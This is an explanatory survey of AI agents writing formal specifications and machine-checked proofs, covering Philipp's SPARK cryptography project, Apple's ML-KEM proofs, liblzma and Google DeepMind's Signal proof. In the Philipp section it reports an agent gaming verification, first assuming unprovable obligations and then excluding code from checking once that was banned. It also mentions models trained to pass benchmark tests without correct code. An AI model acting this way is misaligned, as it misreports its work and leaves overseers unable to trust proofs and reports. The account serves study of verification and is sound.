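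This remedy does not catch vacuous specifications. A contradictory precondition implies every consequence of this sort, and Haiku's lock satisfied three invariants although it never left its initial state. Even "every thread eventually releases the lock it acquires", one of the properties in the 2025 benchmark, holds if no thread ever acquires the lock. So the list needs at least one statement that something can happen, for instance that a valid input exists or that some thread can take the lock. Dubray's checker now reports how many different states a specification reaches. Haiku's reached one, and each of the others reached seven.

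A machine can search for a case on which two independently written formal specifications differ, and a person then only has to decide what should happen in that case. Agarwal and colleagues did not try this, but their repeated runs suggest how many wrong specifications it might catch. GPT-5.3-Codex attempted every problem three times. At least one attempt was right for 75.6% of the problems, and all three were right for 34.8%. The difference, about 41%, is the problems with both right and wrong attempts. A right and a wrong specification must differ on some case, unless the wrong one failed to compile. All three attempts were wrong for the other 24% of problems, where a comparison would help only if they were wrong in different ways.

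A second specification from the same model is weak confirmation of the first, even in another language, because the model might repeat its mistake. In the restaurant study, Mistral's largest model left out the same rule about partial payments all five times it wrote the specification as a plain JavaScript function, and again when it wrote it in TLA+. Specifications from different companies' models are a better check. Gemini, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were all right on 214 of the 581 contest problems, and on another 272 at least one was right and at least one was wrong.

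The last remedy is to have a model translate the specification back into English, so that the user can compare it with the original request. This suits people who can't read Verus, and they would probably notice a sentence like "this condition never holds". But the translation could hide a mistake. "Each value is smaller than the next" could easily come back as "the output is sorted", which matches what the user wanted but omits that the specification forbids duplicate values.

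The closest measurement comes from an experiment without the translation step, in which Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications directly against the English. It approved 49 of 191 wrong specifications and rejected 26 of 336 right ones. The check was useful, but 14% of the specifications it approved were still wrong, compared with 36% of all specifications before the check. A different model might do better at catching errors that the writing model misses.

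Beg and colleagues had a formal methods expert check every specification a model wrote in their experiments. This brings back the human review that verification was meant to reduce, though in Philipp's project, at least, the specifications were far shorter than the code and proofs.

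## What proof missed and tests caught in AI-written security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) appeared in July, four months before Philipp's paper on the solver checkers. It describes an earlier project in which AI agents wrote security software and a program verifier checked it. The agents also wrote nearly all the specifications, which a person then reviewed. The verifier proved everything it was meant to prove, but tests still found bugs in the software.

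### What the agents built

The agents wrote in Ada, mostly in a subset called SPARK that the verifier GNATprove can analyse. Like Dafny, GNATprove relies on solvers to prove individual claims, called proof obligations, such as "this index lies within the array". When a solver fails to prove one, the agent gets an error message and tries again. The agent wrote proofs in Isabelle for two obligations that the solvers couldn't prove.

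| Part | Lines of code | Obligations | Strongest property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Correct results for hash functions, AES and X25519; no run-time errors in the rest |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Correct parsing of certificates and web requests; no run-time errors in the rest |
| TLS 1.3 and Matrix chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
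| IKEv2, for private networks | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| SSH, for remote login | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | Correct results |

A person wrote the hash map and its contracts, so about a tenth of the 49,280 obligations concern human code.

"No run-time errors" means that, on every input, the program never overflows, accesses anything outside an array's bounds, or reads memory it hasn't yet filled. This rules out many of the bugs that attackers exploit. Checking for this would also have exposed the integer that wraps round in the shop's refund function. But the program doesn't have to compute the right answer, so an encryption function that always returned zeros could pass.

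For "correct results", GNATprove must also show that the code agrees with a mathematical model of what it should compute. The model for X25519, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, is arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The agents reached this level only where the mathematics was simple enough to model. None of the post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, has such a proof, and neither does any complete network protocol.

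The supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results. The SSH prototype and the post-quantum schemes ML-KEM and FrodoKEM together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. FrodoKEM alone took about six hours, whereas a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof. Philipp lowers the resulting ratio of 40 to about 20 to allow for time spent on review and on writing instructions for the agents.

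He calls the comparison illustrative. It covers one developer and one program, at the lower level of proof, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about effort. According to slides from the OpenSSL Conference, earlier verified components for TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, took many PhD-student years each. Many of those projects proved much more than the absence of run-time errors, so the effort they took isn't directly comparable.

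### Two bits where the standard has three

FrodoKEM, the program in that cost comparison, also contained one of the bugs.

It lets two parties agree on a secret key, and one of its steps, called Encode, turns a secret message into an 8-by-8 matrix of numbers. The message has 128, 192 or 256 bits, depending on which of three security levels the user chooses. The matrix has 64 entries, so each entry must hold 2, 3 or 4 bits. Longa, Bos and colleagues (2026), in *FrodoKEM*, a draft specification for internet use, call this number B and define each entry as

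> entry = v × q / 2ᴮ

Here v is the number that the next B bits of the message represent, and q is a power of two that depends on the security level.

The agent's code used two bits per entry at every level. At the middle level, B is 3 and q is 65,536. Suppose the message starts with the bits 1, 0, 1. The first bit counts for 1, the second for 2 and the third for 4, so v = 5 and the first entry should be 5 × 65,536 / 8 = 40,960. With only two bits, v = 1 and the same formula gives 1 × 65,536 / 4 = 16,384. At two bits per entry, the whole matrix holds only 128 of the message's 192 bits.

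GNATprove did not flag the bug, because 16,384 fits in its variable and the code never reads or writes outside an array. The code passed the official test vectors (published inputs with their expected outputs) for the lowest security level, where two bits per entry is correct. The vectors for the higher levels exposed the bug.

Philipp's table of results lists FrodoKEM as proved only free of run-time errors, so the proof didn't require any particular encoding. This points to a specification that was too weak to exclude the bug. Philipp gives a more complicated explanation, that the agent misread the standard, wrote a wrong specification and correctly proved that its code met it. That danger is real, because if the agent had written a full specification from the same misreading, the code would have passed that too.

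### A conversation with OpenSSH

The SSH program had a similar mistake in how it derives encryption keys. The standard computes each key from a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening messages, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session number. The agent swapped two of them:

> Standard: hash(K, H, X, session)
>
> Agent's code: hash(K, X, H, session)

GNATprove had proved every obligation for this program too, but none of them concerned the order of the fields. When the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH implementation, the opening exchange appeared to work because it depends only on H, but the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense.

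Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without errors, since both would have derived the same wrong keys. Testing against OpenSSH was useful because other people had written it. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into each, and says nobody separately audited the agent-generated tests.

Human review did catch one false claim of success. In the first version of ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it assumed them with `pragma Assume`, much as Ma and colleagues' models did. Philipp then forbade this in the agent's instructions, and the agent began excluding code from verification in many places instead. He can't ban exclusions outright, because code that communicates over the network needs them, so he relies on the instructions and on people reading the code.

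He thinks the reviewer's main duty is to check the specification against the standard, but he gives no example of a reviewer finding a mismatch. Tests exposed both of the mismatches he describes, so the evidence here is weaker for human review of specifications than for tests.

Proofs of this kind also don't cover timing. A program that takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others can reveal the key to an attacker who measures the difference, even if all its outputs are correct. Code from Philipp's agents had to pass two timing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, but these test for leaks and can't prove there are none. His table lists timing checks for AES, X25519, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, but none for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme that also handles a secret key.

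### A rare error in Apple's code

In May 2026, Apple published proofs for its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are part of corecrypto, a library on more than 2.5 billion devices. The work uncovered a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA implementation. In rare cases, the omission let a value exceed its expected range, and the program produced a wrong result without warning. Apple says conventional testing would not have caught this.

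Apple doesn't give the frequency of the error, but a formula from Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, shows why the claim is plausible. If a bug affects a fraction ε of inputs, the probability that k random tests all miss it is

> (1 − ε)ᵏ

If a bug affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests will miss it about 90% of the time. If it affects one in a billion, a million tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. The FrodoKEM bug, by contrast, changes almost every result at the two higher security levels, so a single test at either level will nearly always reveal it. Test vectors are therefore very good at catching a misread standard but poor at catching an arithmetic slip that affects only unusual values.

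Apple's proofs could find the slip because they cover results as well as run-time errors. Its engineers rewrote the C code by hand in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, and verified with a tool called SAW that the two versions match. Translation software then converted the Cryptol version into Isabelle. The engineers also translated the official standards into Isabelle by hand, and proved in more than 50,000 steps that the code does what the standards require. They also proved that the faster assembly routines Apple had substituted for some of the C routines compute the same results.

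If the engineers make a mistake in the Cryptol version, one of the proofs on either side of it should fail. The proofs would catch a mistake in their translation of the standard only if the code conflicted with that translation. Apple's staff keep full authority over the translation, so they bear the whole risk of misreading the standard.

The project also found an error in someone else's proof, and Apple repaired the proof for the parameter values it uses. Apple still assumes the compiler is correct. For ML-DSA, SAW couldn't cover every message length, so Apple relies partly on tests.

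### Proofs for an old compression library

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove facts about existing C code in liblzma, the compression library that the xz tools use. Someone planted a backdoor in xz in 2024 through the release process, which a proof about the decoder would not have covered.

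By August the agents had completed proofs for 22 functions of the decoder and five supporting ones. The largest function has 338 lines of C, and its proof has 183,268 lines. It took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. The team didn't record how many hours people spent on review, so Philipp's estimate of the savings can't be checked against this project.

The work exposed a fault in the C code. A program may call the decoder with no input, giving it a null pointer, which points to nothing. The decoder then adds zero to that pointer and subtracts one null pointer from another. The C standard that the team used leaves both operations undefined, so a compiler may assume they never happen. In practice they usually give the expected answer, so a test that only compares outputs would be unlikely to reveal the fault.

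The decoder's theorem does not cover this call because its precondition excludes it. An agent that added such a precondition on its own would be excusing faulty code, but here people approved the precondition and the paper discloses it. Anyone relying on the proof must make sure their program never makes the excluded call. They would also need evidence that the verified code behaves like the released library, because the team rewrote some of the library's control flow into a form the proof tools accept.

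People kept control of the specifications in this project, and each agent could edit only its own proof file. An agent that found a goal impossible to prove had to explain why, argue that the claim was still true of the C code, and propose an exact change without making it.

In one such case, the invariant allowed a state in which the decoder was partly prepared to decompress data but set to copy it unchanged. The program can never reach that state, just as the refund program can never have paid out 100 and still have a balance of 50. But the proof could not proceed until the invariant ruled it out. The agent suggested a stronger condition, the person responsible for the specification approved it, and the agents then repaired the proof in nine places.

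Tests also improved the specifications before the proofs began. The team compared their mathematical model with recorded calls to the real decoder, much as SysMoBench compares specifications with traces, and made six corrections to the model as a result. The proofs would probably have failed on the same errors later, since they have to show that the code agrees with the model, but finding errors that way is much slower because checking one file can take hours.

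### A gap between passing tests and passing proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues want AI coding benchmarks to require proofs as well as passing tests. Developers train models to do well on benchmarks, and a model can learn to pass the tests without learning to write correct code. When researchers added tests to HumanEval, an early benchmark, about a third of the previously passing solutions failed. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that better tests help, but argue that no finite set of tests can establish that a program is correct on every input.

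They measured the gap with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on Verina and VeriBench, two sets of small programming tasks in Lean. Each model wrote a function for each task. If the function passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

| Model and benchmark | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 142 | 29 | 0 |
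| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 136 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 44 | 1 | 0 |

The models proved 66 of the 382 functions that passed the tests, about 17%. No proof showed that the tests had accepted faulty code (last column), which is awkward for the argument. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the unproved functions are probably correct. They say they are measuring missing evidence, since a user of those functions has no proof to rely on. That is fair, but the gap between tested and proved functions then measures how well two models wrote Lean proofs, and is little guide to how often tests are wrong. The gap may also shrink quickly. Ma and colleagues' largest model already passes most of its DafnyBench tasks, although Dafny's solver does much of what a Lean prover has to do step by step.

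Better evidence that tests miss bugs comes from six bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark based on real Python projects, where each project's tests had accepted the faulty code. One function was supposed to list the rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. It therefore accepted [1, 0] as a valid rearrangement of [1, 0], because both elements differ from the sorted copy, [0, 1]. A short Lean specification rules out this result, and a proof shows that the faulty function violates the specification.

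However, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote these specifications from reports of the bugs. Someone with the same report could have caught the bug by writing a test with the list 1, 0. The specification covers every other list as well, so it would catch a later variant of the same mistake. Like most specifications written for one purpose, it is weak in other respects, because a function that rejected every rearrangement would satisfy it, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge.

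The security projects support requiring proofs in addition to tests, as Amrollahi and colleagues propose. They also show that what a benchmark requires models to prove matters a great deal. The faulty FrodoKEM encoder would get full marks on a benchmark that required only a proof that the code has no run-time errors. To catch the fault, the benchmark would have to require a proof that the results are correct, against a specification that experts had reviewed. Such a review is more practical for a benchmark than for most software projects, because the same specification is used for every model tested.

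Amrollahi and colleagues think a model could realistically cheat only through a bad specification, because bugs in Lean's kernel are rare. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture makes this view harder to accept.

### Standards that a machine can read

Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the English text and test vectors. Developers would no longer have to translate the standard themselves, as his agents and Apple's engineers did. He expects this to close the gap that led to the FrodoKEM bug, and he expects that an error like the swapped SSH fields would make a proof obligation fail.

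An official formal specification would help only developers who prove that their code gives correct results. The agents never attempted this harder proof for FrodoKEM or SSH, so a specification would have changed nothing unless they had also done it. Greater precision alone probably wouldn't have helped much, because the current FrodoKEM draft already defines Encode in a few lines of pseudocode, with a loop that runs B times. The benefit would come from having a machine compare the code with the definition.

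A formal specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports two errors in a formal specification of ML-KEM in libcrux, a CE Labs library. The two companies are in a bitter public dispute, but anyone can check the first error with arithmetic. ML-KEM's decompression step multiplies a number y by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round a division this way, a program adds half the divisor before dividing, then drops the remainder. The specification instead adds 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs in the neighbouring compression step. With y = 0 and d = 1, it gives 1,664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0.

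The library's running code had the right formula, but the specification had an error. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed the mismatch because the build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Checking them would have revealed the error.

An official specification would have more readers than CE Labs' version. Its publishers could also run it on the official test vectors before releasing it, which should expose an error as gross as this one. Any subtler error would spread to every program that developers proved correct against the specification. Philipp also proposes having several agents work independently from the same standard, so that their mistakes differ, but this would not help with a mistake in the standard.

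A formal specification of SSH or TLS also would not show that the protocol keeps its messages secret, since a program can follow a flawed protocol exactly. None of the protocol programs in Philipp's collection has a proof of security. To get one, he would add a different kind of tool, such as Tamarin, which analyses a protocol's design for possible attacks.

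## The machine-checked proof of Signal's encryption code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published the kind of proof that Philipp's protocol programs lack. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. The agents wrote the proofs in Lean, within a system called AlphaProof Code.

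Researchers had analysed Signal's protocol many times, on paper and with tools such as Tamarin, but they had mostly studied the design rather than the code. Code can implement a sound design incorrectly, as Philipp's SSH program did when it swapped two fields.

### What Signal promises

Signal encrypts each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. The two phones first agree on a shared secret through a handshake called PQXDH. This works even when the recipient is offline, because the recipient's phone has already uploaded the information the handshake needs to a server. The phones then use a new key for each message.

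Signal changes keys so that a thief who copies the current key can't read earlier messages, a property it calls forward secrecy. In a simplified version, the phone uses key k₅, computes the next key, k₆ = H(k₅), and then deletes k₅. H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a thief who copies k₆ can't work back to k₅.

The thief can still compute k₇ and k₈ from k₆. To limit this, the phones regularly agree on a fresh secret s and mix it in, so that k₉ = H(k₈, s). Without s, the thief can't compute k₉ or any later key. Signal calls this post-compromise security. It doesn't help if the thief still has access to the phone and can copy s.

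A mechanism that moves keys forward in this way is called a ratchet. Signal's current scheme, the Triple Ratchet, combines its older Double Ratchet with a new ratchet designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

### From a security goal to a machine instruction

The proof is about a small command-line program linked with libsignal, the library that implements the Signal protocol. The most precise press account, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), reports that the team checked the program as compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors.

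Researchers and several AI models first translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). Chaudhuri told Wired that the team didn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to sitting an exam you wrote yourself, as Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports. AI models did help write the goals, however, so the experts' review is the safeguard against this problem.

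The agents also needed a formal description of the machine. They wrote Lean definitions of the AArch64 instructions, the registers and memory, the system calls, and the way a Linux process behaves. The definition of an instruction gives the state of the machine after it runs. For example, one instruction adds the numbers in registers x1 and x2 and stores the result in x0:

> x0 := (x1 + x2) mod 2⁶⁴

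The "mod 2⁶⁴" describes the same wraparound that caused the heap overflow in Lean's runtime, and a proof about these instructions has to account for it every time the program adds two numbers.

Agents running on Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon then wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides them into about 1.2 million lines on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million on the compiled program. In outline, the two parts combine like this:

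1. On the modelled machine, the compiled program behaves as its specification requires.
2. Under the cryptographic assumptions, anything that behaves this way meets the security goals.
3. The compiled program therefore meets the security goals.

Splitting the argument this way gives some protection against a specification that copies the code's mistakes, as the specifications of Dubray's restaurant software did. If the specification in step 1 described code that leaked a key, step 1 would succeed but step 2 would fail. But a mistake that leaks nothing could pass both steps. For instance, the swapped fields in Philipp's SSH program probably didn't make the keys any less secret.

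The main advantage of this route from proof to running code is that nobody has to trust the compiler, because step 1 is about machine instructions.

Finally, Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and the agents audited the work and flagged about one per cent of the codebase for people to review. The kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what their names suggest. If someone defined "secret" so loosely that every value counted as secret, the kernel would accept a proof that the keys are secret. Human review is meant to catch such problems, but the agents chose most of what people reviewed in this step. If the agents overlooked a misleading definition, people would have seen it only if it was in one of the specifications that the experts reviewed anyway.

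### Three million lines or six and a half

The proof is about 6.5 million lines long. EconoTimes reports that figure from the technical paper, and the two partial counts in Tom's Hardware add up to the same number. Kohli and Chaudhuri's post, as Schneier quotes it, gives over six million. The summary attached to the post gives over three million, which is probably left over from an earlier count.

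Nobody needs to read the whole proof, because the kernel checks it. A sceptical reader should start with the roughly 26,000 lines of security specifications and machine description that the proof also depends on, because the kernel can't establish that they are correct. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, asks who is going to read it all, and puts a paperback at about 10,000 lines over 350 pages. By that measure, the proof would fill some 650 paperbacks, and the specifications and machine description would fill about 900 pages.

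The length of a proof doesn't measure its strength. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project in which agents proved about 5,100 theorems on cryptographic code, including ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3, in 125,000 lines. That proof is about one fiftieth as long as Signal's. The two projects covered different programs, so the ratio doesn't show how much length is added by verifying machine code. But part of the difference must come from the level of detail, since one line of Rust can compile to many instructions and the Signal proof has to account for each.

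The Aeneas project cost an estimated few dollars per line of Rust. Google DeepMind ran its project for Signal free of charge and hasn't disclosed what it cost. It reported that the work took four weeks, which Tom's Hardware compares with twenty years for seL4. But the seL4 figure is in person-years, so it can't be compared with four calendar weeks without knowing how many people and agents worked on the Signal proof. The team also had a head start from Signal's earlier proofs, some of which Signal re-runs whenever its code changes.

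### What the proof takes for granted

The 26,000 trusted lines include security specifications and a machine description, and either could be wrong. A security specification could omit something that users care about. The machine description could differ from the real processor, and the proof would then be about a slightly different program from the one that runs. The assembler exposed an error of this second kind in CompCert's model of the PowerPC, but it would not catch a wrong model of an instruction that the processor does accept.

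The proof also depends on contracts for the low-level cryptographic routines, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. For a hash function, the contract might state that the routine returns the value defined by the standard. The proof of the protocol uses this contract and does not cover the routine's code. If the routine had a bug like the one in Philipp's FrodoKEM encoder, the contract would be false and the security theorem would no longer apply to the running program.

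Contracts of this sort can be proved separately. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, an AI system that verified two Rust libraries without changing their executable code. One of them, curve25519-dalek, does the arithmetic for a widely used family of key exchanges and signatures. Its developers had reported that an earlier verification took three people five months. CryptoProver's proof covers the library's portable version but not the versions that use SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. Someone who relied on this proof to justify a contract would have to know which version their program runs and trust the compiler, because the proof is about Rust source code.

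Other assumptions are about mathematics. No proof about code can establish that a cipher is hard to break. Cryptographers usually show that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its components, and assume that nobody can do that.

The Google DeepMind team used two standard ways of describing an attacker. In a symbolic proof, messages are expressions and encryption is perfect. An attacker who sees a message m encrypted under a key k can learn m only by also learning k, and the theorem is that no series of such moves reveals the secret. In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker can run any efficient program, which is closer to reality because real attackers aren't limited to a list of moves. This kind of proof shows that anyone with a substantial chance of breaking the protocol could use the same method to break one of its components.

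EconoTimes reports that the computational proofs cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. The team's proof that the handshake stays secret against a future quantum computer is symbolic, so the assurance against quantum attack is considerably weaker than the rest. It also doesn't cover authentication. Libnanews points out that in PQXDH's specification, the two parties' assurance of each other's identity still depends on a problem that is hard for ordinary computers.

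Finally, the proof relies on Lean working correctly. Google DeepMind has released the materials, so anyone with enough computing power can run other checkers on them. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture makes this worth doing, though a bug in Lean's kernel is still much less likely here than an error in the 26,000 lines.

### Outside the proved program

The proof doesn't cover all of libsignal. It excludes key generation, and every other protection depends on keys that nobody can guess. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes how the developers of the Debian operating system made a faulty change to OpenSSL that left its keys guessable. If a key generator could produce only 30,000 different keys, an attacker could try them all, however well the rest of the program followed the protocol.

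The theorems are about conversations between two people, so they don't cover group chats. They apply to a program compiled for AArch64 Linux. iPhones and Windows computers run different programs built from much of the same source. Any bugs the proof rules out in the shared source are probably absent from those programs too, but a compiler could still introduce a fault into one of them. The headline of ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) extends the result to WhatsApp. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, but the proof is about a particular program, not every program that follows the protocol.

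The proof also doesn't cover the software around the library. The app has to pass the right message to the right conversation, and the phone has to keep other software from reading the screen. Tom's Hardware notes that the proof wouldn't reveal extra code in a malicious version of the app that copied messages before encrypting them. Someone whose phone already has spyware on it gains nothing from this proof. Encryption still stops anyone who can only intercept the traffic, though, so another commenter on Schneier's blog goes too far in calling strong encryption on an insecure phone worse than nothing.

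The listed properties are also about what an attacker can learn from messages and stolen keys. They don't include leaks through timing, which Philipp's agents had to test for separately.

### Two old bugs put back

The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal that it covered. That could mean the code is good, or that the specifications are too weak to exclude anything. To help tell these apart, the team reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago into test copies of the program. For each copy, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the code violates one of the symbolic security theorems.

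The team chose the bugs and put them in, so the experiment mainly tested the specifications. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* instead describes it as an analysis of older versions of Signal that identified security flaws. Finding an unknown flaw in an old release would test how well the agents search for bugs.

It is valuable as such a test because a proof of violation is much stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove security. An attempt can fail because the agent isn't good enough, as most did in Amrollahi and colleagues' study, whereas a proof of violation shows that the faulty program breaks the rule. Such a proof also shows that the security theorem isn't vacuous. A vacuous theorem, like the sorting specification with a contradictory precondition, would be true of every program, so nobody could prove that a faulty one violates it. The current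 program meets the specification and the broken ones violate it, at least for these bugs. The comparison also ran through the compiled code, so it tested the connection between the machine instructions and the security goal as well as the goal itself.

Two bugs are a very small sample, though. Suppose the specifications exclude a fraction p of all the security bugs that the code might have, and the team had picked two of these at random. The probability that the specifications exclude both is

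> p²

If the specifications exclude only half of all such bugs, they would still pass this test one time in four, and if they exclude only 22%, they would pass about one time in twenty. The bugs also weren't a random sample. Somebody had already found and fixed them, so the people who reviewed the specifications could have known about them. A bug that breaks a requirement nobody has thought of would be a harder test, but it can't be put back into the code because nobody has found it yet.

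The experiment also leaves parts of the proof untested. Both violations involved symbolic theorems, so they don't show that the computational theorems are equally sensitive. A bug in key generation wouldn't have affected any theorem, because key generation is outside the model.

A larger experiment of this kind would be more informative. When a reviewer planted 18 errors in one of Philipp's parsers, the agents' tests missed 15. Planting only two well-chosen errors might easily not have revealed how much the tests missed. AI agents could now plant hundreds of small faults in libsignal and, for each one, try to prove either that the altered program is still secure or that it isn't. Every fault that a reviewer considered dangerous but that left the theorems true would point to a gap in the specifications.

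In the paper, which Tom's Hardware quotes, the team reports that most of its effort went into the specifications and concludes that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The team also found that writing specifications for real code was a stress test for the published literature, which suggests that existing descriptions of the protocol didn't always match the program.

### Whether verified software "cannot fail"

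Tom's Hardware writes that seL4 and CompCert are now bulletproof in practical terms and "cannot fail due to a code flaw, at least for the inputs they control". The article also concludes from the new proof that Signal is safe, though it doesn't use these words for Signal.

CompCert's history contradicts the general claim. Yang and colleagues triggered the bugs in its unproved front end with C programs, the input a C compiler is meant to handle. SeL4 also depends on unproved code and assumptions, which its developers list. Both programs are very reliable, in large part because of their proofs, but neither proof covers the whole program.

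The same confusion is behind the dispute between Symbolic Software and CE Labs. In February 2026 Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries, which CE Labs had promoted as verified. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both statements can be true if the vulnerabilities were in code without proofs, but the first is more useful to a customer, who installs the whole library.

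The Signal proof shows only that the compiled test program keeps the listed security properties against the modelled attackers, provided that the processor behaves as the 26,000 lines describe, the low-level routines meet their contracts, the keys are unpredictable and nobody can break the underlying cryptography. This is still a strong result, and it excludes mistakes that ordinary testing could miss for years. But even under those conditions it doesn't exclude every failure, since a program that crashed before sending anything would still keep its messages confidential.

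Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, called the use of AI agents to translate live code into Lean theorems "a major breakthrough" in a statement that ETV Bharat quotes. He said that earlier verification had focused on smaller portions of the code and that the new work gives Signal "even greater confidence" in its privacy guarantees. Bruce Schneier, an independent security expert, wrote a week after the announcement that it "seems like a good thing" but added no analysis. Kohli and Chaudhuri, also quoted by ETV Bharat, claim that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this before, with or without AI. How true that is depends on what "like this" means, because researchers had already verified components of TLS, which is more widely deployed than Signal.

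Signal Shot, a separate project to verify Signal with Lean, may provide a useful independent check. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) presented the project in April. If Signal Shot's participants write their own specifications, a machine could search for cases where theirs and Google DeepMind's disagree, and people would need to examine only those cases instead of 26,000 lines.

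## Keeping a proof valid while code and tools change

Google DeepMind's proof is about one compiled program. When Signal's developers change the source code, the compiler produces a different program, and the proof covers only the old one. Each release therefore needs a check of evidence currency, meaning whether the proof still applies. By October 2025, Signal had set up a routine for this check for a smaller set of proofs.

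### Proofs that run with every change

Those proofs are about the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet (SPQR), the newest part of Signal's Triple Ratchet. Signal developed them with Cryspen, the maker of libcrux. Some accounts of Cryspen's dispute with Symbolic Software call the company CE Labs.

Each time a developer sends a change to GitHub, a server automatically runs a series of checks on it, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Signal says that during these checks, a tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language for writing programs and proofs, and F* then tries to prove several claims about the translation.

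One claim is that the code never panics, which is Rust's term for stopping abruptly when something has gone wrong. Signal's developers fill the code with assertions, conditions they believe always hold, and the app crashes if one is false. Proving that the code never panics therefore proves every assertion.

The README for Signal's *SPQR* code lists one other result, that the finite-field arithmetic is correct. The ratchet needs this arithmetic because its post-quantum keys are too large to attach to a single message. In outline, the sending phone cuts a key of 1,184 bytes into 37 chunks and calculates extra chunks from them, so that any 37 are enough to rebuild the key. Similarly, a straight line through the numbers 3 and 5 continues to 7, 9 and 11, and any two of these five numbers, with their positions, are enough to recover the original pair. An arithmetic error could make the receiving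 phone rebuild the wrong key.

If a proof fails, the build fails, and the developer has to fix it. Suppose someone edits a function so that it reads chunk number n without checking that chunk n exists. F* can no longer prove that the read stays in range, so the build fails even if no test has used a bad n. Signal reports that the repair is usually as simple as adding a precondition or postcondition, or returning an error when a value is out of range. Returning an error handles the bad value, while a precondition makes callers responsible for avoiding it. F* checks callers in the translated code, but it can't check callers in the rest of the app.

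Bhargavan (2025) writes for Cryspen in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that the proofs cover only the core of the new code. They also don't show that SPQR keeps messages secret. That evidence comes from handwritten models in ProVerif, which, like Tamarin, analyses protocol designs. CI checks these models too, but no tool checks that they match the Rust code. Signal wrote the code to resemble the models closely so that people can compare them. If a developer swapped two steps in the code and forgot to update the model, ProVerif would still report success.

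SPQR also relies on libcrux for its post-quantum key exchange. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports a byte-order bug in unproved libcrux code that caused decryption failures in Signal's new ratchet. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so he is a party to the dispute with Cryspen.

### Unchanged code whose proof stopped passing

A proof can stop passing even if nobody touches the code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes routines for moving data between memory buffers that he had proved correct in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the latest prover could no longer complete the proof.

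This happens because a prover searches for a proof within a time limit, and its developers keep changing the rules of thumb that guide the search. These changes make many proofs easier to find, but some harder. Programmers help the prover by adding assertions, which in SPARK are intermediate facts that it proves first and then uses. Ochem had suspected that some of his assertions would become less useful as provers changed.

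He knew how to repair the proof: run it, find the checks that failed, allow more time, and add or adjust assertions where that wasn't enough. He expected this to take several days and had put off revisiting the code for years. Then he gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his original blog post, and with a few high-level hints it finished the repair in about an hour. He also had it reduce the effort the proof needs, which cut the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. A proof that finishes well within its time limit is probably more likely to survive the next change of prover.

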